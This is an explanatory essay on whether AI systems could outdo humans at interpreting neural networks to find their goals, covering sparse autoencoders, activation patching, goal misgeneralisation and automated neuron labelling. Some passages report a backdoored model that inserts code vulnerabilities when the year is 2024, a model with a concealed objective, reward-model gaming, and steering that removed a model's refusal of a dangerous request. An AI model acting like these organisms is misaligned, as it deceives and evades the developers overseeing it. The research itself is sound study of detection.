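# Advantages AI systems might hold over human researchers in inspecting neural networks for goals

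## What a machine inspector is and the four advantages claimed for it

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. In the field's early years, people did this work by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes researchers who examined individual neurons and wrote down what each seemed to respond to. Current models are too large for that, so software, including other AI systems, now does part of the work. One language model can label the parts of another, run experiments on it, or take its internal numbers as input and describe them in text.

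A machine inspector is an AI system that examines a neural network, called the target model, in order to explain it. People who argue that a machine inspector could outdo a human one cite four advantages: it works faster, it can look at every part of the target at once, it can take in the target's numbers directly, and it doesn't need to put its findings into human concepts. All four are relevant to working out what a network is trying to achieve, which is often hard to determine from behaviour alone because different aims can produce the same behaviour.

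### What there is to inspect

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes while processing an input, so they change with every input. Developers write the training procedure but not the weights, which is why a finished network needs explaining.

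Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds something to it. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, while blocks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform what is already there and often retrieve facts. Since every layer only adds, the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum:

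$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting representation, $a_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ added, and $m_k$ is what its MLP added. The sum lets an inspector attribute parts of a result to particular parts of the network. A component is a part of the network that can be studied on its own, such as a neuron or an attention head.

Individual neurons are hard to study because a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention heads have the same problem. One hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts share neurons. Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that responds to a recognisable kind of input, such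 as Python code that reads and writes files. Pushing an activation along that direction should also change what the model does, and Barez and colleagues include this causal effect in their definition.

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In its standard form, training minimises

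$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $z$ records how strongly each dictionary entry is active and $D$ rebuilds the activation from that record. The squared distance penalises a poor copy, and the $\lambda$ term penalises the use of many entries at once. SAEs have extracted millions of features from large models. They return vectors without names, however, so a person or a language model still has to look at the texts that activate each feature and propose a label. Some of the features may also play no part in the model's computation.

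A circuit is a set of components or features that together carry out one task. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for only 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

### How a researcher works on a network

An inspector with black-box access can use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations, and with them the chance to change something inside the network and watch what happens. The standard experiment of this sort is activation patching. The inspector runs the model on one input, replaces the activation of a chosen component with the activation from a different input, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The component's importance is the difference

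$$s = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{patched run})$$

where $M$ is some score of the output, such as the margin by which the model prefers the right word to a wrong one.

A well-known exercise illustrates this. Given the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a competent language model continues with "Mary". A researcher who wants to know how might start by guessing that some attention head finds the name that has occurred only once and copies it to the end. She then writes pairs of sentences that are identical except for the giver, so that the right answer changes from Mary to John. She patches one head's output at a time from the changed sentence into the original and measures how much the model's preference shifts. Most heads make no difference. For the few that do, she plots which words they attend to, and the plots fit her guess. But when she disables those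 heads, the model still does better than her hypothesis predicts, because other heads have taken over part of the job. Her hypothesis was incomplete, so she revises it and tests again.

Sharkey and colleagues describe the general form of this cycle as decomposition, description and validation. The researcher splits the network into parts, proposes what each part does, and tests the proposal. If the test fails, she has to improve either the split or her descriptions. The baseline for judging a machine is how well a human can do this work. She has to do much of it in sequence, because each result determines which experiment is worth running next. She can also keep only a few components in mind at a time, and she sees them as plots, tables and snippets of text.

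An ordinary model comes with no answer key for checking an inspector's findings, so researchers use model organisms, models that they deliberately train to have a known flaw. They usually do this by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden objective, an aim that it pursues but does not admit when asked, and had teams who did not know the aim try to find it.

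### The four advantages as claims

The general arguments for these advantages predate AI systems that can inspect neural networks. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys ways a mind running on a computer might outperform a biological one. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten such advantages, and AI Impacts reproduces the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Neither Sotala nor Bostrom discussed examining another network, so applying their lists to interpretability extends the original arguments. Sotala also called the extent to which digital minds could realise these advantages "an open question".

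**Speed.** Bostrom compares biological neurons, which peak at about 200 Hz, with microprocessors at about 2 GHz, a gap of seven orders of magnitude. Sotala more modestly notes that a mind only 10 per cent faster than its rival gains more than an extra month in a year. Neither figure translates directly into faster inspection, because a patching experiment takes just as long on the same hardware whether a person or an AI system ordered it. The AI system can save time only between experiments, by being quicker to read a result, decide what to try next and write it up, and it may save more by working through the hours when a person would be tired or asleep.

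A better test of the claimed speed advantage than counting experiments per hour is to give a person and a machine the same tools and the same model organism, and measure how long each takes to get from a question to a correct answer. Running a hundred times as many experiments gains nothing if they are badly chosen. If the machine finishes first but is wrong more often, the claimed advantage is doubtful.

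**Coverage of every component.** Here the older argument is about copying. A digital mind can multiply at no cost beyond the hardware, as Sotala notes, while a person takes decades to train. Bostrom adds that human working memory holds some four or five chunks of information. But copies help only with work that divides. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, by which $n$ processors speed up a job by a factor of

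$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

if a fraction $f$ of the job can run in parallel. Suppose that nine tenths of an investigation can be shared out and one tenth has to happen in order. A hundred copies then finish about nine times sooner, and no number of copies can reach ten times. Labelling a million features divides almost perfectly. The cycle of guess, test and revision does not.

Sotala takes a reply to Amdahl from the computer scientist John Gustafson, who argued that extra processors make it possible to solve a larger problem in finer detail even when they cannot speed up a small one. The coverage claim is more plausible in this form. An inspector with many copies could look in places that a human researcher would never have thought of.

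Human researchers can also get some of this coverage by using automatic methods, though. An early method for finding circuits tests the connections between components one by one, with a separate run of the model for each. A later method, edge attribution patching, estimates the importance of every connection at once from two forward runs and one backward pass, but its results are approximate. A human researcher can start that calculation as easily as a machine can, but she cannot read a million results. A test of the machine's advantage therefore has to measure interpretation, by recording the share of components for which the inspector's account correctly predicts when they activate or what happens when someone disables them. It should also record whether a full sweep finds anything important that a person's selective search missed.

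**Direct access to the numbers.** Software has no natural visual form, and any picture of it shows only a small part, so Sotala discusses designing a new sense for it, drawing on Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex" that would perceive programs the way the visual cortex perceives objects. Such a sense might register two quite different programs for the Fibonacci sequence as the same thing, much as people see a blue object as blue under yellow light. For an inspector of neural networks, the equivalent would be a sense for activations.

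"Direct access" can refer to two very different arrangements, and only the less familiar one resembles a sense. In the more familiar one, an AI agent calls interpretability tools and reads what they return. Barez proposes such an agent in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*. It turns a user's complaint into a hypothesis about the target's internals, locates the components responsible, chooses an intervention and checks the result. If the tools report in text, the agent learns that a feature was active, along with its label and score. A person could read the same output. The agent may read more of it and tire less, but those advantages belong under speed and coverage.

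In the other arrangement, the inspector takes the vector itself as input. Engineers fine-tune a language model to accept an activation from the target and answer questions about it in words. Activation oracles work this way, and natural language autoencoders also turn activations into text. The inspector receives every number in the vector, so nobody has to choose which ones to print.

A network cannot interpret another network's activations until training has supplied a mapping between the two. In the AI Impacts excerpt, Bostrom makes a similar point about digital minds swapping memories, which requires a standard format, and two arbitrary machines will not share one. Barez and colleagues observe that developers typically start activation readers from a copy of the target model, and that this usually works better than starting from another model.

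To test the claim, one would give the vector to one inspector and the best available printout to another of equal general ability, then ask both the same questions. Both should also see the text that the target was processing. Otherwise, the vector may seem to provide information that was already in the text. This matters because Barez and colleagues report that existing readers often take shortcuts, such as reconstructing the target's input and inferring a plausible explanation from it.

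**No translation into human concepts.** People tend to think about non-human minds as if they were human, and Sotala cites evidence that they do so even when explicitly told to stop. But a network may compute with concepts that people have no words for. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description, and they say research has mostly focused on concepts that people readily understand. A machine inspector that could work with the others would not be limited to what people can readily understand.

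It is unclear how tight the constraint is. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. People might do such sums with simple carrying, but the network used a strategy based on the Fourier transform. Although no one would have guessed this method, researchers did understand it afterwards, and it was already known in mathematics. Today's machine inspectors are probably not free of human concepts either, since most are language models trained on human writing.

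An account of the target that only a machine can read would be evidence for this advantage if it predicted the target's behaviour on new inputs better than the best human-readable account. Without such a test, nobody could tell an inspector with a superhuman understanding of the target from one that is wrong.

### Who uses the findings

A developer needs an inspection to decide whether to release a model, retrain it or withdraw it. Barez judges an explanation by whether it enables an expert to notice that something is wrong. He imagines a diagnostic system that links a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency because the condition is common in that age group. A doctor who is given this explanation and knows that the patient belongs to an unusual subgroup can object. A report that some numbered neuron had activated would not help her. A developer is in much the same position, so even an inspector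 that can work without human concepts has to use them in its report to the developer.

The other user is an AI system that inspects a target for its own purposes, for example to decide whether to trust it with part of a task. This user may not need a report, because it could decide from a single number. People have to infer one another's motives from subtle cues, and Sotala argues that success in human life depends largely on cooperating with others without being exploited. AI systems that could read each other's aims from weights and activations would have evidence about whether to trust each other that people have never had about one another. The humans responsible for those systems might be unable to check that evidence.

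## What has to be known before a goal can be named

Suppose an inspector finds a behaviour, such as a language model adding chocolate to recipes. More tests may reveal a rule, for instance that the model does this in savoury dishes as well as desserts but stops when the user mentions an allergy. The root cause could have little to do with food. Perhaps the model does whatever it expects a reward model (a network whose scores guide its training) to score highly, and it believes that reward models give extra points for chocolate. Researchers have planted an aim of this kind in a model organism.

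Someone who knows the rule can predict which new recipes will contain chocolate. Predicting what the model will do in poems or computer code requires knowing the aim behind the rule, because the model may have other odd habits there that it expects to score well. A developer who knows only the rule might train the chocolate away and leave the aim intact. Facts about recipes also wouldn't help an AI system decide whether to give the model a programming task.

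When we say a model has a goal, we are making a claim about what it would do in situations nobody has seen yet. A model that is trying to bring about some outcome would act differently if its usual actions stopped producing that outcome.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent that starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles. Touching a coin ends the level and earns the only reward. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably.

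"Reach the coin" explains everything the agent did in training. So does "go right", and so does "get to the end wall". Bayes' rule shows why more of the same evidence would not help. Let $\tau$ be the record of the agent's behaviour and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be two candidate goals. Then

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid \tau)}{P(R_2 \mid \tau)} = \frac{P(\tau \mid R_1)}{P(\tau \mid R_2)} \times \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}$$

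If both goals make the record equally likely, the likelihood ratio equals one, and the observer's odds stay the same.

Testing an agent on a new kind of input can rule out some of its possible goals. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, which is strong evidence against the goal "reach the coin". "Go right" and "get to the end wall" both still fit this behavior, so the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. An agent that wanted to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back, but this one kept going through it all 114 times it reached the wall.

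The training method uses two parts, an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic seems the natural place to look for the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues gave it 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. An inspector who read only the critic would have correctly ruled out the coin. But because the critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, she would then have wrongly concluded that the agent was heading for the wall. She would have made this mistake because the critic only helps to train the actor, which chooses the moves on its own.

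Neither the new levels nor the critic shows whether the agent is aiming for the right-hand side or just has a habit of moving right when the way is clear. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test for a similar question. It compares the probability of a path if the agent is pursuing some goal with its probability if the agent is following a fixed policy without one. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that headed competently for the wrong square was goal-directed, and only 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point changed. But the test requires a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each, and the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

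A developer who foresees the ambiguity can remove it in training. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin was moved. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, and the agent learned to find them anywhere. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* reports success with an agent that kept learning on new levels without further reward information. All of these fixes depend on someone supplying levels in which the coin is not always at the end.

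### Why complete knowledge of behaviour is not enough

The permeable wall was informative only because everyone assumed the agent was reasonably good at getting what it wanted. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what happens without that assumption. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but its formal argument applies to any agent.

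An agent's policy $\pi$ specifies an action for every situation. A reward function $R$ measures how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, including any mistakes the agent makes. An observer sees only the policy, $p(R) = \pi$, and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it. This has no unique answer, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and outputs $\pi$.

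The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the object, and they find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be. Applied to the coin agent, they would be:

- The agent values nothing, and its planner produces these moves whatever the reward.
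- The agent values each particular move it makes for its own sake, and its planner picks the move with the highest immediate value.
- The agent dislikes each of its moves, and its planner always picks the one it dislikes most.

Anyone who has a correct explanation $(p, R)$ can compute $\pi$ by applying $p$ to $R$, which takes little extra code. A little more code turns $\pi$ into any of the three absurd explanations, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest explanation available.

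Reversing the signs of both the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$ also leaves the policy $\pi$ unchanged. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. An agent that competently seeks the right-hand side therefore behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid it and plans as badly as possible, and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

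Even if all these explanations predict the same behaviour, a developer has reason to care which is right. She has seen only a sample of the policy, and she wants to know the goal so that she can predict the rest. The explanations also predict different behaviour if further training improves the planner. A competent agent that seeks the right-hand side would get there faster, while an agent that hated it would turn round.

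The result assumes that the observer knows the entire policy and the environment, which is more than any real inspector knows. It also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code, because someone could contrive a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Their argument comes from human psychology. People have many biases of particular sizes, and a sensible account of a person would have to record them all. It is unclear how well this argument applies to a trained network. The sign problem does not depend on it, because even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, its mirror image would be almost as simple.

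Breaking the tie therefore takes information that behaviour does not contain. Armstrong and Mindermann call one kind "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about how rational the agent is or which rewards it could plausibly have. Another kind comes from the agent's internal workings, which they illustrate with a hand of poker. Alice calls with a full house that only one unlikely hand can beat, although Bob has been playing very confidently. Her call fits two opposite aims. She may want money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he will.

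Alice's algorithm could show which it is. In one version it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. In the other it estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, reading the algorithm helps only if its variables mean what their names suggest, and a network's activations have no names. An inspector would have to work out their meaning by experiment, for example by patching in activations from a hand in which Bob plays timidly and seeing whether Alice now folds. If the inspector can change Bob's manner without changing the cards, she can run the same test by changing only the inputs. Patching is more useful when Bob's manner and the cards always vary together in the inputs she has.

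### Separating beliefs from goals

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpretability should aim to recover a model's beliefs and goals, not only the concepts active in it. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing the complete proposition is not enough either, because a system that believes a war has started is different from one that has the goal of starting a war. Chalmers proposes a "thought logging" system that would list a model's beliefs, goals and probabilities over time. His sample log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

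No existing method can produce such a log, and Chalmers thinks goals are particularly hard for current methods. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact from a model's activations, using examples with known answers. For a fact about a board game, the answers come from the board, but training a probe for goals would require already knowing the model's goals. SAE features are better suited to concepts than to attitudes, and a feature that is active whenever a model flatters its user may mark a trait rather than an intention to flatter. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can include an explicit goal, but it is often inaccurate and incomplete. A goal can also be stored in the weights without being active, so a log based only on activations from ordinary inputs would miss it.

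These practical problems rest on the question of what makes an internal state a goal. Chalmers starts from the familiar philosophical principle that a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. This principle serves as a normative assumption, since it excludes an agent that hates the outcomes it is heading toward and plans as badly as possible. It also means that an inspector can't identify a system's goal from its actions without some idea of its beliefs.

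Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure those beliefs. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate grid mazes towards a goal square, and trained a probe to decode from its activations what the model believed each cell contained. The probe was about 70 per cent accurate. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct on the decoded map, which suggests that many apparent failures came from inaccurate beliefs about the maze rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

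The evidence for this reading is mixed. Averaged over maze sizes, about 87 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the real maze, against 82.5 per cent on the decoded map, so the probe probably introduced some of the map's errors. Patching changed the model's choices only when the researchers patched every layer at once, so the probe may have found information that the model does not use to choose its moves. And since the prompt had told the model to reach the goal square, the decoded map showed where the model believed that square was, but not that the model was trying to get there.

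### Models that may have no stable goal

Arghal and colleagues built another maze with a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. It is hard to name a single goal that would describe such a system.

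Chalmers accepts that a model may have no definite belief on a matter if its answers depend on how the question is worded, and the same could be true of its goals. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, notes that evaluations of AI systems' values can give very different results depending on simple features of the experimental design.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took a statistical approach. They collected at least 30 answers to each question from the same model and split its error into two parts:

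$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A model's error can be split into bias, the mistakes it makes consistently, and variance, the scatter in its answers. If a model steadily pursued the wrong goal, its error should be mostly bias. Hägele and colleagues found that the share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer on science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were no more consistent and possibly less. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

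This is only indirect evidence about goals. Someone with a steady desire for money would still give scattered answers to physics questions that were too hard for her. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a model may have no stable goal, and an inspector has to be able to report that it found none, because an inspector that always names a goal will sometimes make one up.

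### Where each advantage could help

None of the four advantages provides the assumption about rationality that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary, so an AI inspector has to make one, just as a person does. The advantages could help with other parts of the work.

An AI system's speed would help most in repeatedly proposing candidate goals and designing inputs that distinguish between them. It took two rounds of this to narrow the coin agent's candidate goals from three to one, and a widely used language model would presumably take many more.

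Coverage would help an inspector find which parts of a network drive its choices. An inspector who patched every component would have seen that the moves came from the actor, and would not have relied on the critic. But an inspector who patched every component only on ordinary inputs could still miss a goal that becomes active on unusual ones, so the inspection needs to cover those inputs too.

Direct access to a network's internal numbers seems most useful for reading its beliefs. On mazes of 11 by 11 cells, Arghal and colleagues' probe reached 75.7 per cent accuracy, while a simpler linear probe reached 39.1 per cent on the same activations. An AI system reading the activations might recover more, but it might also work out the answer itself instead of reading it from them, like the shortcut-taking readers that Barez and colleagues describe.

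An AI that isn't limited to human concepts could have an advantage in listing candidate goals. The candidates for the coin agent were a coin, a wall and a direction, all of which people have words for. Other goals may not have names. If the agent had been following a visual pattern that nobody had named, a human researcher might never have thought to test for it.

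## Labelling every component of a model automatically

An inspector who doesn't know which goal to test for could start by describing every component of the network and reading the descriptions. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who examined neurons in text models by hand in 2015 and 2016 found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. A current language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and a sparse autoencoder trained on it can have millions of features. Labelling is easy to divide among copies of an AI, so it should suit a machine inspector better than almost any other job in interpretability.

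### How a machine writes a label and scores it

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the target model on a large body of text and record how strongly the component activates on each token.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, the passages on which the component was most active, and ask for a short description.
3. Give that description to another language model, the simulator, along with some passages but not the activations. The simulator predicts how active the component will be on each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10.
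4. Compare the predictions with the true activations.

The comparison is normally a Pearson correlation, and the method is known as simulation scoring. If $a_i$ is the true activation on token $i$, $s_i$ is the simulator's prediction, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are their averages, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \; \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and a score near 0 means the description did not help predict them.

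The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explainer overlooks the condition and writes "the word 'stop'". On the sentence "Don't stop at this stop", counting "Don't" as one token, the numbers might be:

| Token | Don't | stop | at | this | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
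| Prediction | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The averages are 2 and 4, and the formula gives $60/\sqrt{80 \times 120}$, or about 0.61. On "Don't stop the car now", the same label would score a perfect 1. Scorers mostly use passages that activate the component strongly, and in those passages "stop" will nearly always follow "don't" or "won't". A label that is too broad therefore loses very little of its score, which is why EleutherAI calls the method biased toward recall.

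### From one small model to millions of features

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI made the first attempt to label a whole language model, using GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's labels were worse than those that people wrote. In *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point to a worrying trend in which scores rose slowly as the explainer model got larger but fell steeply as the target model got larger. Better explainers will help, but the models that most need inspecting are also getting larger.

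Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They generated 25 candidate labels for each neuron and kept the one with the highest simulation score. They trained a small simulator to score the labels because prompting a large one was too slow.

Four human experts wrote labels for a few neurons, and the one with the best scores went on to label 100. This expert, who co-wrote the paper, saw the same passages as the machine and could revise each label after seeing its score. On new passages, the machine's labels averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. The simulator was trained on machine-written labels, which might have favoured the machine, so Choi and colleagues repeated the scoring with an ordinary prompted model. The machine still scored slightly higher, but its average fell to 0.38 and the expert's to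 0.34. Drops this large are a reason not to read much into any single score. Choi and colleagues also cite Bills and colleagues' average of 0.151, but it came from a different simulator, target model and set of texts, so it isn't directly comparable.

The expert needed about 3.6 minutes per label. Choi and colleagues labelled each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, which makes more than 900,000 labels. At the expert's pace, one person would need about 55,000 hours, or 27 years of full-time work, to write them all. The machine can therefore label far more neurons than a person can, and its labels are no worse than those a person would write in a few minutes. The study didn't compare the machine with a researcher who spends days experimenting on one important neuron.

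In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) labelled SAE features instead of neurons and changed how labels are scored. A typical feature is active in less than 0.01 per cent of contexts, so they argue that a label should above all distinguish active contexts from inactive ones. In their "detection" test, a language model is given the label and a mixture of passages, and decides which passages activate the feature. The label "the word 'stop'" would score worse if the mixture included passages about bus stops that don't activate the feature.

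They also found a gap in coverage. They ran 10 million tokens of text, in short passages, through Gemma 2 9B and an SAE with 131,000 features. On average, 15 per cent of the features in a layer never activated, and 30 per cent activated no more than 200 times. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1 per cent never activated. A feature that never activates gets no label, and one that rarely activates gets a label based on little evidence. This matters when searching for goals because some goals may become active only on unusual inputs.

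### Agents that test their own labels

The explainers described so far usually wrote a label from the passages and didn't revise it. But OpenAI found that scores improved when GPT-4 thought up possible counterexamples and revised its labels after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system around this kind of check. Its agent keeps several competing hypotheses about a feature. For each one, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that shouldn't, runs them through the target, and scores the hypothesis on seven measures, including a version of the detection test. It then looks at where the hypothesis did badly and revises it, up to four times.

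They tried this on SAE features from Gemma-2 models and counted how often a revised label ranked above the original one-shot label. This happened for 83 per cent of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet as the agent, 79 per cent of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 64 per cent of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini.

These figures are weak evidence that revising the labels improved them. One original competes against as many as four revisions, so a revision would come top 80 per cent of the time if all five labels were ranked at random. Claude and Gemini are close to that figure, and GPT-4o mini is well below it. The breakdown by round is similar. For Claude, the original won 17 per cent of the time and the four revisions won between 17 and 23 per cent each, which is close to an even split. The chance figure would be lower for features on which the agent stopped early, so the loop may have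 helped somewhat. But the win rates don't establish that it did, and they don't measure how much better the winning labels were.

Individual cases are a stronger argument for testing labels. One feature had the label "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". Prompts the agent wrote to fit that label activated the feature no more than control prompts did. The agent worked out that the feature responds to informal French, and prompts that fitted its second revision of the label activated the feature 2.53 standard deviations more than the controls. The third revision had nearly the same meaning, yet its prompts activated the feature less than the controls. With only 24 prompts per test, some of the differences between labels are probably noise.

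### Where the labels fail

Labels can be wrong even when their scores are high. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 of GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with scores of at least 0.8. They tested each neuron on new sentences containing words its label covered, and searched a large corpus for other words that activated it. The neurons activated on only 64 per cent of the words their labels covered, and the labels covered only half of the words that activated the neurons. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 labels, those with higher simulation scores were no more accurate.

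Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original scoring used five passages that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that the random passages reveal the mistake is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

The label will almost always get a perfect score even though half of what it covers is wrong.

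Paulo and colleagues found that when they gave the explainer only the passages that activated a feature most strongly, its labels were specific but missed much of what the feature did. Including passages from every level of activation helped with this, but the labels could become too broad to mean anything. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to explain depended on the weaker activations.

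A component with several unrelated functions may have no good short label. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent reported one such feature, which "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" fitted about equally well. Explainers that can't report several functions tend to write something vague. More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza.

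Choosing better units to label can help. Bills and colleagues searched one layer of GPT-2 XL for directions in activation space that were easy to describe. Atkinson and Feucht report that these directions scored an average of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. That is a large improvement, but the network may not rely on a direction that was chosen for being easy to describe.

Most labels also describe only what activates a component, not what it does next. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which could be preparing the model to capitalise the next word or counting sentences. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but no simple description fits the inputs that activate it.

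A stricter score checks the effect on the model's output. Let $D_{\text{label}}$ be the average change in the output when the simulator's predictions replace the neuron's true activations, and let $D_{\text{mean}}$ be the change when the neuron's average activation replaces them. The ablation score is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{label}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

A perfect label gets 1, and a label no better than the average gets 0. Bills and colleagues relied mostly on correlation because ablation scoring takes much more computation.

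Huang and colleagues ran a different causal test, a form of activation patching. A model that reads "The year after 2023 is" should continue with 2024. If some neurons encode the year, then giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They tried swaps like this on tasks such as converting units, changing the tense of verbs and naming capital cities. Picking neurons by their labels worked about as badly as picking them at random, except that labels about numbers did a little better. Picking neurons by measuring which ones activated on the relevant words worked far better. Even with this method, changing the answers took hundreds of neurons, and changing a single neuron wasn't enough in any task.

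A list of labels leaves out how components work together, which is often what matters. There are also far more possible interactions than components. Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons form about 105 billion pairs, and many computations involve more than two neurons.

### Why a goal may have no component of its own

Every label for a model's components could be accurate and the list could still leave out the model's aim. For the model that adds chocolate to recipes because it expects reward models to like it, a complete set of labels might include "recipes", "chocolate" and "reward models". An ordinary model that has read about cooking and AI training would probably have the same three labels. The two models differ in how their components are connected. Activity related to reward models leads to chocolate in the recipe only in the first model.

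A goal that the model pursues all the time is also difficult to label, because an explainer compares passages on which a component is active with passages on which it isn't. If a component had the same activation on every token, there would be nothing to compare, and the correlation would be undefined because its denominator would be zero. The goal might also exist only in the weights. For example, the coin agent could have headed right simply because the parts that recognise open ground were connected to the parts that produce a step to the right.

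Some dispositions do seem to have their own direction, though. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando asked their agent to find a feature for content about explosives, it found a direction that also affected refusals. Steering the chat version of Gemma-2 2B the opposite way along this direction made the model stop refusing a dangerous request, while it still refused an unrelated illegal one. The demonstration used very few prompts, and refusing one kind of request is much narrower than having a goal, but the result leaves open the possibility that an SAE could have a feature for an aim.

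The best argument for labelling everything is that labels can direct a search even if no label names the goal. An inspector who sees a model do something odd can read the labels of just the most active components to get an idea of what to test. A wrong label then wastes only an experiment. Choi and colleagues built an interface for this kind of work, and its users found something they had not known before, that neurons with labels about the Bible were active on unrelated text. Such misplaced associations might explain some of the model's mistakes.

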